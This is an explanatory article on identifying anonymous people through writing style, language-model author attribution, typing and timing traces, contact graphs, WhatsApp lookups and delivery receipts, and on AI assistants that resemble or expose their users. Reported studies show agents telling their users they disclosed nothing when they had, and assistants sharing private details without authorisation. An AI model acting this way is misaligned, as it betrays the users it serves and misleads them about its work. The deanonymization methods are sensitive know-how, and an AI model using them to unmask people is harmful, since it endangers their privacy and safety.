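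A recent attempt to identify Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous creator of Bitcoin, shows how difficult it is to identify a writer by style. According to Techdirt's *The Risks Of Anonymity In The Age Of Generative AI*, the journalist John Carreyrou tried computerised stylometry without a satisfactory result. He then looked at vocabulary, hyphenation mistakes and British spellings, which, along with other coincidences, led him to the computer scientist Adam Back. Back denies being Nakamoto. The spellings are weaker evidence if many other plausible candidates share them.

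### Why chat is difficult

The most obvious problem is that chat messages are short. *Authorship detection of SMS messages using unigrams* (2014) tested a simple method that only counts how often each person uses each word. The table combines its results with figures from a summary in *Forensic Authorship Analysis of Microblogging Texts Using N-Grams and Stylometric Features* (2020). The program had to choose among 20 people, so guessing at random would be right 5% of the time.

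| Known messages from each person | Unknown messages examined together | Correct author |
|---|---|---|
| 500 or more | 1 | about 41% |
| 500 or more | 20 | about 88% |
| 400 | 20 | about 80% |
| 100 | 20 | about 61% |
| 50 | 20 | under 48% |

Examining more than about 20 unknown messages together improved the results only a little. More candidate authors made the task much harder. In another test, with 81 authors and at most 50 messages from each, a program attributed only 20% of messages correctly.

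Research on tweets shows a similar pattern. Wang reports that a neural network picked the correct author out of 50 54% of the time when it had 50 known tweets from each author, and 76% of the time when it had 1,000 from each. With 1,000 authors and 200 known tweets from each, its accuracy was 36.5%.

Verification can work with less text than attribution among many people. On a German benchmark, systems achieved an F1 score of about 0.78 on texts of 25 words and almost 1 on texts of 900 words. F1 combines precision and recall, and a score of 1 means both are perfect. Twenty-five words may be only three or four chat messages, so a single exchange can provide some evidence, but far too little to support an accusation.

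**Changes of register** are a second problem. A register is the kind of language that suits a situation's purpose, medium and participants. In one study, 21 American students each wrote in six genres on six topics. A program with examples of five topics correctly attributed 94% of texts on the sixth, but its accuracy fell to 82% when it had examples of five genres and had to attribute texts in the sixth. An official account and a private one usually differ in both topic and register.

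A later study used the same students' writing and gave separate results for chat. A program that counted character sequences identified the writer correctly 39% of the time when the known and unknown chats were about the same topic, and 28% when the known chats were about one other topic. When it had chats about several other topics, accuracy rose to 57%, partly because it also had more text. This suggests that a long chat export covering many parts of someone's life is more useful to an attacker than the same person's messages about a single hobby.

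People also adapt their style to whoever they are writing to. Hanne may use full sentences with her manager and fragments with Jonas, and she may have picked up some of Jonas's abbreviations after years of chatting with him. A difference in style is therefore weak evidence that two accounts belong to different people.

A person's writing style also varies with the device they use and changes over time. In a study of Twitter, the distance in style between a person's phone tweets and computer tweets was about 1.4 times the distance among their phone tweets. In German texts, authorship verification scores fell from 0.90 for pairs written up to a year apart to 0.69 for pairs nine or ten years apart. Someone who compares tidewrack's current posts with a blog Hanne kept as a student may find little resemblance.

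### Naming the author of a single text

All of these methods need samples of each candidate's writing. The newest language models can sometimes do without them, because they have already learned many people's writing styles from their training data. Techdirt reports that the journalist Kelsey Piper gave Claude Opus 4.7 only 125 words of an unpublished political column, and it named her as the most likely author. It also recognised her from a school progress report, but needed about 500 words to recognise her from an unpublished fantasy novel. Piper has published a great deal under her own name, and a few tests by one person cannot show how often models can do this.

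Desai, Iyyer and colleagues tested this ability on 18,677 texts. They gave each model one text at a time and asked who had written it. The models had no web access, tools, list of candidates or samples of anyone's writing. The texts had either never been public or had appeared after the models' knowledge cutoff, so the models could not have memorised who wrote them.

The largest set contained 15,136 anonymous reviews that 3,342 researchers had written for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews. Claude Opus 5.5, released less than two months earlier, did so for 49%, and GPT-6.1 Sol for 22%. On a sample of 2,000 reviews, giving Fable 5.2 the public list of 3,672 reviewers raised its accuracy from 55% to 76%. The highest score it could have reached was 84%, because some reviewers had opted out of the list.

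The researchers also tested 1,258 Reddit comments, for which the model had to give the exact username. Fable 5.2 succeeded with 31% overall, but the result depended heavily on how active the person had been in the same community over an earlier 12-month period:

| Posts and comments in that community | Comments tested | Correct username |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 2% |
| 1–50 | 569 | 13% |
| 51–200 | 254 | 33% |
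| 201–500 | 223 | 54% |
| More than 500 | 165 | 69% |

The 2% is one correct answer out of 47. It applies to people who had not posted in that community during those 12 months, and even occasional posters were considerably easier to identify. Every comment had at least 200 words, far more than most chat messages. Nobody has shown that a model can identify a writer from messages as short as "running late, start without me".

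As in Wen and Li's tests, the model's confidence was a good indicator of whether its answer was right. On the public texts in the study, Fable 5.2 gave a quarter of its answers a confidence of 25% or more, and 87% of those were correct. It named the wrong person with a confidence of 80% or more in only 0.3% of its answers.

### Familiarity and reasoning effort

Developers do not publish their training data, so Desai and colleagues could not check how much of each person's writing a model was trained on. They gave the model only a name or username and asked it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. These ratings predicted the results well. Fable 5.2 attributed none of the ICML reviews correctly for people it rated 0, but 76% for people it rated 3.

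Opus 5.5's familiarity ratings were better than account activity at predicting which Reddit accounts it could identify. This may be because the training data cover some communities more thoroughly than others. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 79% of comments in a forum about the programming language C++ but only 13% in one about anthropology. The researchers suggest that AI companies may favour text about programming because it helps their models write code.

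Reasoning effort made the largest difference for people whom the model knew slightly. The researchers tested this on 442 comments from 216 Reddit accounts. The table gives Fable 5.2's accuracy:

| Familiarity with the account | Low effort | High effort | Maximum effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| A little familiar | 8% | 18% | 38% |
| Moderately familiar | 70% | 71% | 85% |
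| Very familiar | 88% | 90% | 89% |

A model recognises very familiar writers almost immediately, so further reasoning adds nothing. With slightly familiar writers, reasoning seems to help the model recall weakly stored facts, as it does when models answer questions about obscure subjects. The percentages for the "a little familiar" group are rough because it contained only 19 accounts. Still, writers who are only slightly familiar to a model are less protected if an attacker pays for more reasoning.

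### An agent that measures style

An AI agent can also collect samples of a suspect's writing and measure their style, which works even if the model's training data didn't include that person. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes such an agent, built around GPT-4.1 and tested on news articles. The agent looks for clues to an article's topic, date and publisher, searches for possible authors, and compares the article with their known work.

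To compare two texts, ordinary software calculates nine measures, including average sentence length, the amount of punctuation and the proportion of words that appear only once. The language model assesses tone, subjectivity and general style, then uses all these results to estimate how likely it is that the same person wrote both texts.

In one test, the agent had to decide whether a particular journalist had written each article, and half of them were by that journalist. With 500 known articles, it reached an F1 score of 0.827. Without the measurements, the language model reached only 0.681, partly because it tended to conclude that any two articles differed greatly in style. The agent scored 0.674 with ten known articles, and having more than about 300 improved its score very little. When it had to distinguish among ten journalists, its score fell to 0.363.

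The agent did much worse without a suspect. When it searched the web for 20 possible authors, the right one was among them only 1.2% of the time, and it identified nobody correctly. With a prepared database of journalists and their articles, the right author was among the 20 candidates 78% of the time. Even then, the agent's first choice was correct for only 7.8% of articles, and the right author was among its top three for 15.6%.

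Measuring style in this way is therefore more useful for checking whether a suspected person wrote a text than for finding a suspect in the first place. The results may not apply directly to chat. News articles are longer than messages, but they are probably more alike because editors tend to remove personal quirks. A current model would probably do better than GPT-4.1.

### Whether style or subject matter gives people away

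The models that scored highly in the November study may have relied on content as well as style. A reviewer who keeps recommending the same obscure method, for example, can be identified whatever their writing style. Desai and colleagues tried to separate the two in several ways. For 34 recent papers on language technology, they gave Opus 5.5 five keywords describing the topic and asked it to name two researchers who worked on it. At least one was an author of the paper 12% of the time. This rose to 53% when the model was given the title and abstract, and to 76% when it read the full text and was asked who wrote it.

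A similar test used 789 journal reviews. Opus 5.5 correctly identified the reviewer 2% of the time when given only the title and abstract of the paper under review, and 28% of the time when it read the review itself. Knowing who works on a subject is clearly not enough to identify the reviewer. But a full review contains the reviewer's opinions, expertise and favourite references as well as their style, so style cannot account for all of the improvement.

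Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer for 80% of the reviews that cited the reviewer's own work and for 17% of those that did not. On the ICML reviews, the model's explanations tended to mention technical reasoning and earlier research when its answer was correct, and more often mentioned the review's format when it was wrong.

One of its correct answers shows how the two kinds of evidence can combine. The writer of a review for the journal *Nature Sustainability* described themselves as mainly a wellbeing researcher and had a specialist's view of how economic growth affects happiness. According to the model's explanation, this left only a few candidates, and British spelling with slightly non-native phrasing ruled out most of them. This reasoning is plausible, though a model's explanation may not match how it reached its answer.

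Other research also suggests that models rely heavily on subject matter to recognise a writer. Wang describes an experiment on Amazon reviews in which a model that used only content words reached an F1 score of 0.795, while one without access to them reached 0.786. Either kind of evidence was enough on its own, so a writer who changes only style or only subject matter may still be recognised. Desai and colleagues found that using AI to disguise a text's style offers only partial protection.

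### People who write mostly in private

Hanne writes thousands of messages a year, but hardly any are public under her name, so a model that relies on its training data should have trouble recognising her. Fable 5.2 would probably fail to identify her from 200 words of her chat with Jonas, much as it failed with the reviewers who were unfamiliar to it. Private writing protects her only while it stays out of training data, and a leaked or published chat could end up there.

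Tidewrack's position is different because she has posted in an open group for three years. A model trained on those posts might recognise her writing in an anonymous comment elsewhere. But in the Reddit tests, the correct answer was only a username, which in her case would be "tidewrack". An observer would still need to connect that name to Hanne.

Colleagues in the swimming group and anyone with an export of Hanne's chat with Jonas already have samples of her writing, so they don't need a model with prior information about her. The SMS results suggest that a few hundred known messages and about 20 unknown ones can be enough to pick out the writer from 20 people, although those messages probably differed less in register than Hanne's accounts do.

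Style is also most useful when personal details have already narrowed the candidates. About 20 people fitted Tidewrack's work with medicines and her training abroad. A likelihood ratio of 200 from the style comparison would raise the odds that she is Hanne from 1:19 to about 10:1, a probability of 91%, without any mention of the greyhound. But if Hanne spells everything out at work and abbreviates only among swimmers, the comparison might give a ratio of 5, and the probability would be only 21%.

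## Typing, timing, contacts and other traces outside the text

If the swimming group were closed and encrypted, outsiders couldn't read tidewrack's messages, but some observers could still record when she was active, which groups she had joined and whom she contacted. Software on her phone could also record how she typed. Traces like these rarely identify anyone on their own, but they can link two accounts or help pick one suspect out of several.

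### Typing rhythm

Software that receives keystrokes can time them. *Machine Learning-Based Analysis of Free-Text Keystroke Dynamics* (2021) lists the basic measures, including how long a person holds each key and the time between one key and the next. One person may linger on the space bar but move quickly from "t" to "h". These habits are partly physical, so they should vary less with the topic than vocabulary does.

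A messaging app, a separately installed keyboard or a web page can collect these times. Jonas can't, because his phone receives only the finished message, though it may show him that Hanne is typing. To link two accounts by typing rhythm, a collector has to see the typing in both. If both accounts are on one phone, software there usually has easier ways to link them. Typing rhythm therefore matters most for people who keep separate devices but use the same company's keyboard or website on each. Even then, someone who types with two thumbs on one device and ten fingers on the other may have a quite different rhythm on each.

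People are much easier to recognise by how they type when the text is fixed, such as a password, than when they write freely. *Keystroke Biometrics in Response to Fake News Propagation in a Global Pandemic* (2020) mentions a system whose accuracy fell from 90% on fixed text to 23% on free text. By 2020, newer systems had error rates below 5% on free text, but only for verification, which checks whether the typist is a particular suspect.

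Such systems can accept a stranger or reject the right person, and making them stricter reduces the first error but increases the second. Researchers therefore often report the equal error rate, which *Free-Text Keystroke Dynamics for User Authentication* (2021) defines as the rate at which the two errors are equally common. If that rate is 5%, comparing tidewrack's typing with that of 5,000 other people would produce about 250 false matches.

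*TypeNet* (2020) cites a stricter system that does better. With only three seconds of typing, it accepted the right person 81.6% of the time and a wrong one 0.1% of the time. At that rate, it would still produce about five false matches among 5,000 people, and its data came from only 37 users. Typing rhythm may add useful evidence against a suspect, but these results do not show that it can identify one in a large group.

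### Hours of activity and reply delays

Members of a group can see when each person posts, and the service can see the times of messages in every chat. *Digital Stylometry* (2016) describes a simple way to compare two accounts by these times. A program counts each account's activity in 74 categories: 24 hours, 7 weekdays, 31 days of the month and 12 months. If tidewrack posts at 3 a.m. on Tuesday 14 April, the program adds one to the counts for "3 a.m.", "Tuesday", "14th" and "April". It compares the two accounts' counts as if they were word frequencies. The researchers chose these categories because people commute at certain hours, pay bills on certain days of the month and take holidays in certain months. They tested the method on 5,612 people with two accounts each.

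Matching accounts by when they post takes a fair amount of activity, because someone who writes twice a month has no pattern to compare. *User characterization for online social networks* (2016) reports that Fredrik Johansson and colleagues compared how many posts each account made in different time windows, in sets of 50 to 1,000 users, and used only accounts with more than 60 posts.

Hanne's night shifts make her posting hours more distinctive than those of someone who posts every evening after dinner. But her work account may be active during her shifts and the tidewrack account just after them, so an observer who compared only the hours might rule her out as the person behind tidewrack.

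The order and spacing of messages could reveal more than the totals. *A Deep Metric Learning Approach to Account Linking* (2021), which linked accounts at web scale, used only the hour of each post but suggested that the time between a person's actions might be highly distinctive. Reply delays are one example, though they may reflect the relationship more than the person, since Hanne may answer Jonas within a minute and her manager the next morning.

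A company that tracks people across websites can compare the times it saw someone browsing a site with the times of public posts there to find that person's account, as *Invisible Trails?* (2026) describes. One visit may coincide with thousands of posts, but few accounts will have posted during many of the same visits. The researchers matched times to within 60 seconds and found that how often people posted was a critical factor.

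### Groups and contacts

Members of a group can often see who else belongs to it, and the service needs to know where to deliver each message. Someone observing network traffic may also be able to work out who belongs. *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp* (Gegenhuber, Frenzel and colleagues, 2025) mentions earlier research that identified members and administrators of particular channels on several services despite encryption. When someone posts a large video, for example, members' phones receive a burst of data. A phone that receives such bursts at the same times as a channel's posts for weeks probably belongs to a member.

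The contact graph is the network of who communicates with whom. Hanne could open a new account under another name and use it to write to Jonas, her sister and the same two swimmers. Hardly anyone else would have those four contacts, so the service could notice the overlap without reading any messages. Her friends' address books could also link the two accounts. WhatsApp users can let the app upload their contacts' numbers, and if several friends have saved both of Hanne's numbers, the pair will appear in several uploads.

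*Modelling Memory for Individual Re-identification in Decentralised Mobile Contact Tracing Applications* (2020) ran simulations on records of real encounters and found that people who had met few others were far easier to identify, because a large number of encounters added noise. The study covered physical meetings, so the result may not hold for messaging contacts.

Removing the names from a contact graph offers limited protection. *Active Re-identification Attacks on Periodically Released Dynamic Social Graphs* (2019) considers an attacker who plants fake accounts in a social network before its operator releases an anonymised copy of the graph. The attacker finds the fake accounts in the copy by their known pattern of connections, then recognises each target by which fake accounts it is connected to. Each updated copy lets the attacker refine earlier guesses. The attack depends on the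 graph being released, so it is a greater concern for published research data or leaks than for everyday chats.

### Combining hours and groups

Suppose Hanne has joined two local groups with both of her accounts. One sends out tide warnings and the other is for people who work nights. Another member notices that tidewrack and Hanne are in both groups and that both are often active between 3 and 5 a.m. The member wonders how many other people's accounts would fit equally well. With invented figures for an area with 400,000 other accounts, the calculation is:

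| Clue | Share of accounts that fit | Accounts left |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in the area | All | 400,000 |
| Often active between 3 and 5 a.m. | 1 in 50 | 8,000 |
| Belongs to the tide group | 1 in 100 | 80 |
| Belongs to the night workers' group | 1 in 200 | 0.4 |

The estimate of 0.4 other accounts that fit is too low, because multiplying the shares assumes that the clues are independent. People in the night workers' group are clearly more likely than others to be awake at 4 a.m. The group has 2,000 members, of whom 20 would also be in the tide group if the two memberships were independent. If half of those 20 are often active in the small hours, 10 other accounts fit. Hanne's account is then one of 11 candidates rather than probably the only one, and the case against her is weak.

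The number would be higher still if night workers who swim tell one another about both groups. An observer who can see both membership lists can count the people in both, and a service with complete records can count the accounts that fit all three clues. Outsiders have to estimate, so they are more likely to mistake a coincidence for proof.

### Looking up every WhatsApp account

WhatsApp lets people find their friends by checking which numbers in their address books have accounts. Anyone could also submit numbers they had made up. Between December 2024 and April 2025, Gegenhuber and colleagues at the University of Vienna and SBA Research, an Austrian research centre, generated 63 billion plausible mobile numbers in 245 countries and found that about 3.5 billion had accounts. They checked around 7,000 numbers a second from a single university server, using five WhatsApp accounts. WhatsApp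 did not stop them, apart from one temporary ban caused by the researchers' own mistake.

About 57% of the accounts had a public profile picture, and 29% had a public "about" text. Some of these texts linked to the person's LinkedIn or Tinder profile or contained a work email address, which connects the accounts without any inference. The researchers also downloaded 77 million pictures from accounts with numbers beginning +1, the code for the US and some other countries. Software detected a human face in about two-thirds of a random sample of 500,000. Someone with such a collection could build a tool that finds a stranger's phone number from a photo of their face.

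Old leaks can also link a phone number to a name. A Facebook dataset that became public in 2021 listed names alongside phone numbers, often with employers and home towns. Of its 488 million valid numbers, 58% still had active WhatsApp accounts. If tidewrack's number is in that dataset, other swimmers who can see her number can identify her without an AI agent. WhatsApp has since introduced usernames, and Schurter (2026) reports in *WhatsApp führt Benutzernamen ein* that users will no longer have to reveal their numbers.

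The most serious finding for people with two accounts was that encryption keys could link the two. Each device publishes a long-term key that others use to start an encrypted chat with it, and no two devices should have the same one. This key stayed the same when the researchers moved an account to a new number and, in some cases, when they logged out and set up an account with a different number on the same phone. A stranger who looked up both numbers could therefore tell that they probably belonged to the same person. Someone who had bought a new SIM card to escape a stalker would have had no reason to suspect this.

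The researchers told Meta in September 2024 that WhatsApp did little to limit automated requests, and reported the specific risk of mass lookups in March 2025. Meta began working with them only around the start of September 2025. By early October, they had confirmed that new protections worked, and they deleted their data before publishing. WhatsApp now limits how many different accounts, public pictures and "about" texts one user can look up. It also stopped revealing when a picture had changed and fixed the reuse of keys on Android. These changes make mass collection much harder, but someone who already has Hanne's number can still check whether she uses WhatsApp.

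### What delivery receipts reveal

When a message reaches a phone, the app automatically sends back a delivery receipt. Users can turn off read receipts, which show that they have opened a message, but not delivery receipts. The time a receipt takes to arrive depends partly on where the phone is and what it is doing. 9to5Mac's *Location data could be exposed in WhatsApp, Signal, and Threema* (2022) reports that researchers used this delay to infer users' locations with more than 80% accuracy. But the method worked only at roughly the country level, and each measurement required sending the target an ordinary message.

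In *Careless Whisper*, Gegenhuber, Günther and colleagues (2024) obtained receipts from WhatsApp and Signal without the target noticing, by sending specially crafted messages that the target's app acknowledged but did not display. They needed only the target's phone number and could do this every few seconds for hours. The method did not work on Threema, the third app they tested.

The table gives typical delays for WhatsApp on the iPhones they tested:

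| What the phone is doing | Time until the receipt arrives |
|---|---|
| Screen off | About 2 seconds |
| Screen on, WhatsApp not in use | About 1 second |
| WhatsApp closed within the last 30 seconds | About 0.5 seconds |
| WhatsApp open | About 0.3 seconds |

Every device on an account sends its own receipts, so an observer can also tell when someone's computer comes online. In a test outside the laboratory, the researchers tracked a team member's trip to the office one evening. The receipts from a home computer stopped at 19:28. The phone then switched from wifi to the mobile network, and its pattern changed again during a call. At 19:45 the phone was back on wifi, and soon afterwards a work laptop came online, which the researchers could identify as a Mac. But the test covered only one journey, and the team member later explained what had happened at each stage. On Android phones, the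 delays varied by model, so an observer would have to work out the pattern for each one.

Receipts could also help to link accounts. If Hanne's manager had her number, the manager could check whether her phone was in use whenever tidewrack posted. The researchers did not test this. A match would be weak evidence because many people use their phones at the same times, but if Hanne's phone was repeatedly off when tidewrack posted, that would be good evidence that tidewrack was someone else.

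The researchers reported the problem to Meta and Signal in September 2024. Meta passed it to its engineers, and Signal did not reply. By that November, WhatsApp appeared to have fixed a related leak in Firefox that revealed whether a user was looking at the WhatsApp tab. heise's *WhatsApp and Signal* reports that the main problem was still exploitable in December 2025, when a tool for tracking WhatsApp users in this way was publicly available. WhatsApp can block large numbers of messages from unknown accounts, but would not tell heise how many messages trigger the block. Signal's developers pointed out that users can stop others from finding them by phone number, which keeps strangers from sending them any messages, including these hidden ones.

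The Hacker News' *WhatsApp Patches 3 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that WhatsApp also had an Android bug, since fixed, that exposed users' internet addresses, and that scammers may have used it. An internet address gives a rough location, and two accounts that repeatedly use the same one may belong to the same household.

### What Signal, WhatsApp and Telegram record

**Signal** keeps the least data. In October 2026, US prosecutors in Washington subpoenaed it about four phone numbers. According to anoni.net's *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats* (2026), only one number had an account, and Signal supplied the time it was created and the date it last connected. Signal also can't see profile names or pictures, because the app encrypts them with a key it shares only with the user's contacts.

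The same article reports that Google DeepMind used AI agents to prove that the encryption of Signal's one-to-one chats has certain security properties. The proofs cover how two devices set up a chat and update its keys, but not group chats or Signal's servers. Delivery receipts can still reveal a phone's activity even if the keys are secure.

**WhatsApp** stores its users' phone numbers, any address books they have uploaded, and the metadata listed in its privacy policy. Consumer Reports warns that police with a warrant can find out whom a user has contacted, while WhatsApp says it keeps no general log of whom users contact. These statements can both be true if WhatsApp starts recording a user's contacts only after it receives an order.

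**Telegram** can see the most, because its ordinary chats are not end-to-end encrypted. It has the data to build a contact graph, and it can also read the message text needed to compare content and style.

### What an AI agent adds

All of these results came from counting, timing or conventional machine learning. None of the studies tested whether an AI agent could identify people by combining several of these traces. An agent run by an outsider would have no access to keystrokes or the services' internal records, but it could use posting times, visible membership lists, profile pictures, "about" texts and anything people had written in public.

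An agent's main advantage is that it can do this tedious work cheaply. It could collect three years of posting times from one account, write a short program to compare them with another account's, and check the result against a list of group members. *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* came closest to testing this when its agent uncovered a volunteer's affair by noticing that two relationships overlapped. This shows that an agent can draw conclusions from dates, but not that it can link accounts by their hours of activity.

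Weak traces can together make a match probable. Twenty people fit tidewrack's work and training, and a weak match in writing style put the odds that she is Hanne at 5:19, or 21%. If the two accounts' similar active hours are 10 times as likely when one person runs both, the odds rise to 50:19, or about 72%.

But the figure of 10 might come from comparing Hanne with the general public, while the remaining candidates all handle medicines and several may work nights. Among them, similar hours might be only twice as likely if Hanne is tidewrack as if someone else is, which gives odds of 10:19 and a probability of about 34%. An agent that missed this would report that Hanne was probably tidewrack when tidewrack was more likely to be someone else.

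## AI assistants that take on their user's behaviour

An AI assistant that works for Hanne may already have most of the traces that an outsider would have to gather. While doing what she asked, it might tell someone a fact she wanted to keep from them, or write messages so similar to hers that they could be used to identify her. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies the second possibility. Behavioural transfer is the tendency of an AI agent to show the topics, values, moods and style of the person who uses it.

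### How an assistant learns about its user

The software around an assistant's language model saves text about the user and adds relevant parts of it to later requests. Using the assistant doesn't normally retrain the model itself. OpenClaw, a free program for running a personal agent on one's own computer, works like this. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the files in which OpenClaw users set out an agent's beliefs, personality and routines, and what it should carry over between sessions.

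An agent also picks up a great deal that nobody wrote down for it. The table gives invented examples for Hanne.

| Source | What happens | What the assistant can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | Hanne asks at 4 a.m. how to sleep after a night shift | Her working hours |
| Stored memories | The assistant saves a note that she has a greyhound | A fact it can use months later |
| Files | She asks for help with her CV | Her employers, training and address |
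| Corrections to drafts | She shortens a message to Jonas but not one to her manager | How she writes to each of them |
| Connected chats | The assistant reads her chats to remind her of plans | What other people tell her, and how they write |

Hanne's corrections may reveal the most about her style, because they show where her writing differs from the model's. An assistant with access to all her accounts also has her work messages, tidewrack's posts and her chat with Jonas in one place. It doesn't have to work out that the accounts belong to one person, because Hanne connected them herself.

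### From a private chat to the wrong reader

Hanne tells Jonas that she has a job interview at another hospital on the 14th and asks him not to mention it. Her assistant, which she allows to read her chats, saves the note "Job interview, 14th, 10 a.m." The note doesn't include where the information came from or that it was a secret.

Two weeks later, her manager asks in the work chat whether she can cover the morning of the 14th. Hanne tells the assistant to answer. It searches its notes for that date and writes that she can't, because she has an interview at ten, but could do the 15th. The reply is polite and accurate, but it reveals to her manager that she wants to leave. The assistant could have just written "Sorry, I can't that morning".

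Something similar, though less serious, happened to Leonardo Borges, who built an agent called Liv and added it to group chats with his friends. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (Borges and Gill, 2026) reports that when a friend suggested lunch on a Friday, Liv told the group that Borges had nothing on that day except a family call at 11 p.m. He had not authorised it to share this. Liv also wrote in its messages that a worse leak could happen if it saved something sensitive from a private chat in a memory file and a group session later loaded that file.

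An agent can also reveal facts about its user through its actions alone. *AgentTell* (2026) examined agents that browse the web for their users. An agent that opens the help page for a particular subscription shows the site which subscription its user has, and one that registers through a congregation's own page reveals the user's religion. In 34.5% of the 4,663 sessions in which something leaked, the agent told its user that it had disclosed no personal details. Hanne therefore can't rely on her assistant to tell her what it has revealed.

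### Agents and their owners on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network where AI agents running on OpenClaw post and comment, opened in January 2026. Most agents that had posted were publicly linked to their owner's Twitter/X account, so Luo and colleagues could compare agents with their owners. They collected the agents' posts from the first week and up to ten recent tweets from each owner, which gave them 10,659 agent-owner pairs.

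The study measured 43 features of each owner's and each agent's writing, including topics (such as cryptocurrency), moral and political values, mood, and style (such as sentence length and the use of capital letters). For each feature, it ranked the owners and the agents separately, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

| Dimension | Features with a significant correlation | Median correlation | Strongest significant correlation |
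|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | 5 of 6 | 0.101 | Cryptocurrency, 0.166 |
| Values | 6 of 7 | 0.043 | Political leaning, 0.061 |
| Mood | 10 of 12 | 0.064 | Negative sentiment, 0.153 |
| Style | 16 of 18 | 0.077 | Capital letters, 0.174 |
| All | 37 of 43 | 0.067 | Capital letters, 0.174 |

"Significant" means that chance would rarely produce such a correlation, even with 43 features tested. The researchers also paired agents with owners at random 10,000 times. On the same 37 features, agents resembled their real owners more than the randomly assigned ones, so the resemblance isn't just due to everyone on Moltbook liking the same subjects.

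The resemblance is weak, however. The squared correlation, which is the share of the variation in one ranking that the other accounts for, is about 3% for capital letters, the strongest feature, and less than 0.5% for the median feature. Luo and colleagues argue that the correlations are still notable because ten tweets give only a rough picture of a person. They also say that one person's style on two platforms correlates at only about 0.10 to 0.15, but the work they cite is about how speakers in film dialogue adapt to each other, so it isn't a good basis for comparison.

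They also used embeddings to compare everything an owner had written with everything the agent had written. The average similarity was 0.287 for agents paired with their own owners and 0.205 for random pairs. The gap is about half the standard deviation among the real pairs. If the scores of random pairs vary about as much, an agent would resemble its own owner more than a randomly chosen user about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

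### Where the resemblance comes from

An owner could have told the agent how to behave. Luo and colleagues could not see the private files that hold such instructions, but they could see agents' public bios, which agents write from their settings when they join Moltbook. Among the roughly half of agents with no bio, 33 of the 37 features remained significant, and the median correlation was 0.074, slightly higher than in the full sample.

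Their second test was whether pairs alike in one dimension were also alike in others. All six correlations between the dimensions were positive, averaging 0.092. There would be little reason to expect this if one owner had specified only topics and another only tone. The strongest correlation, between mood and style, was 0.224, while those involving topics were all below 0.05. Sharing a subject such as cryptocurrency did not explain the results either. When the researchers shuffled only agents whose pairs had the same mix of topics, 28 of 30 other features still matched the real owner better.

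Luo and colleagues conclude that the agents most likely picked up these traits through everyday use, but stress that they haven't proved it. An agent without a bio can still have detailed private instructions, and one thorough description of the owner could affect every dimension at once. Borges, for example, deliberately modelled Liv's personality on his own humour and way of writing. A more direct test would compare a new agent with one that the same person had used for months.

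The agents may also have influenced their owners' tweets. The paper's introduction says that the tweets were all older than the agents, but its description of the data says that the researchers took the most recent tweets, without checking whether they were older. Some owners may have been tweeting about their agents or repeating what the agents wrote.

How to prevent the resemblance depends on its cause. Hanne can edit her assistant's written instructions if they cause it, but if it comes from everyday use, she would have to limit what the assistant sees or remembers.

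### Posts that people may have written or requested

Moltbook was meant only for agents, but Ning Li (2026) notes in *The Moltbook Illusion* that a security flaw let people post as any agent. Owners could also tell their agents what to post. Li tried to detect human influence from the timing of posts. OpenClaw wakes agents at regular intervals, so an agent left alone should post at fairly even gaps, while an owner who steps in makes the gaps less even. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, the timing suggested human influence for 54.8% and an autonomous agent for 15.3%, and was unclear for the rest.

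Luo and colleagues repeated their analysis without accounts that seemed to be under human control. Their stricter filter used Li's threshold for uneven gaps between posts. It removed 2,142 agents, and 32 of the 37 features remained significant. But about 61% of the agents in their sample had posted only once or twice, and the filter could not detect human control of those accounts because it needs at least two gaps to compare.

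They also split the sample in two by each of 18 signs of automation, such as how regularly an account posted. Many features still matched in every half, so human posting probably doesn't explain the whole result. It could explain some of it, because a person who posts as their own agent will resemble themselves.

### What the agents revealed

Luo and colleagues had a language model, Claude Haiku, look for personal information about the owner in all 44,588 posts. They ignored any type of information that already appeared in the agent's bio and counted only the cases in which the model was highly confident. By this measure, 34.6% of the agents had revealed something:

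| Information about the owner | Share of all agents |
|---|---|
| Occupation | 27.3% |
| Location | 12.1% |
| Family and relationships | 6.1% |
| Habits and routines | 4.6% |
| Money | 4.0% |
| Health | 1.0% |

Many of these disclosures were mild. For example, an agent that said it helped its owner develop Android apps counted as revealing the owner's occupation. Other agents described illnesses, debts or an owner's complaints about their partner.

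Two of the researchers checked the AI judge by reading a sample of the posts. They rejected 12% of its high-confidence findings and found disclosures in 1.7% of the posts it had passed as harmless. They also left out 3,381 less certain findings, more than half of which were probably correct, so the judge is more likely to have missed disclosures than to have overcounted them. But the judge had no way to verify whether a statement was true, and a language model that writes about "my human" may invent the human's troubles.

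It is also unclear how many owners wanted their agents to share this information. Almost half of the disclosing posts were negative about the owner or mocked them, and Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that many disclosures were unintended. Some owners may have asked for jokes about themselves, but few would have asked their agent to discuss their debts.

Agents that resembled their owners more were slightly more likely to reveal something about them. The researchers scored the similarity between each agent and its owner on all 43 features. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 1.32-percentage-point higher chance of disclosure, after adjusting for differences such as the number of posts. For an agent with average risk, that is an increase from 34.6% to about 35.9%. Among owners with ten tweets, whose style the researchers could measure better, the increase was 3.40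 percentage points.

This does not show that resemblance causes disclosure, because an owner who gives an agent access to more files and chats may make it both more like them and more likely to reveal something. The link is also too weak to be much use as a warning sign, so an assistant that sounds nothing like Hanne could still tell people where she works.

The early users of Moltbook were also unusual. The data cover only its first week, when many of the agents' owners worked with software or were interested in cryptocurrency. The owners had also chosen to let an agent post in public. Hanne's assistant would mostly write to people she knows, so the 34.6% figure is weak evidence of how often it would reveal something about her.

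### Finding an unknown owner

Luo and colleagues started with pairs of agents and owners that were already public. They did not test whether an agent's behaviour could identify an unknown owner, and no published study appears to have tested this.

An agent's general resemblance to its owner is probably not enough to identify them. If an agent resembles its owner more than a random user 63% of the time, about 1,850 people in a group of 5,000 would match it better than the owner does. But an agent that mentions its owner's job, town and greyhound reveals the kind of details that other agents have already used to identify people from their own posts. For someone who wants to stay anonymous, what their agent says about them is probably a greater risk than how much it sounds like them.

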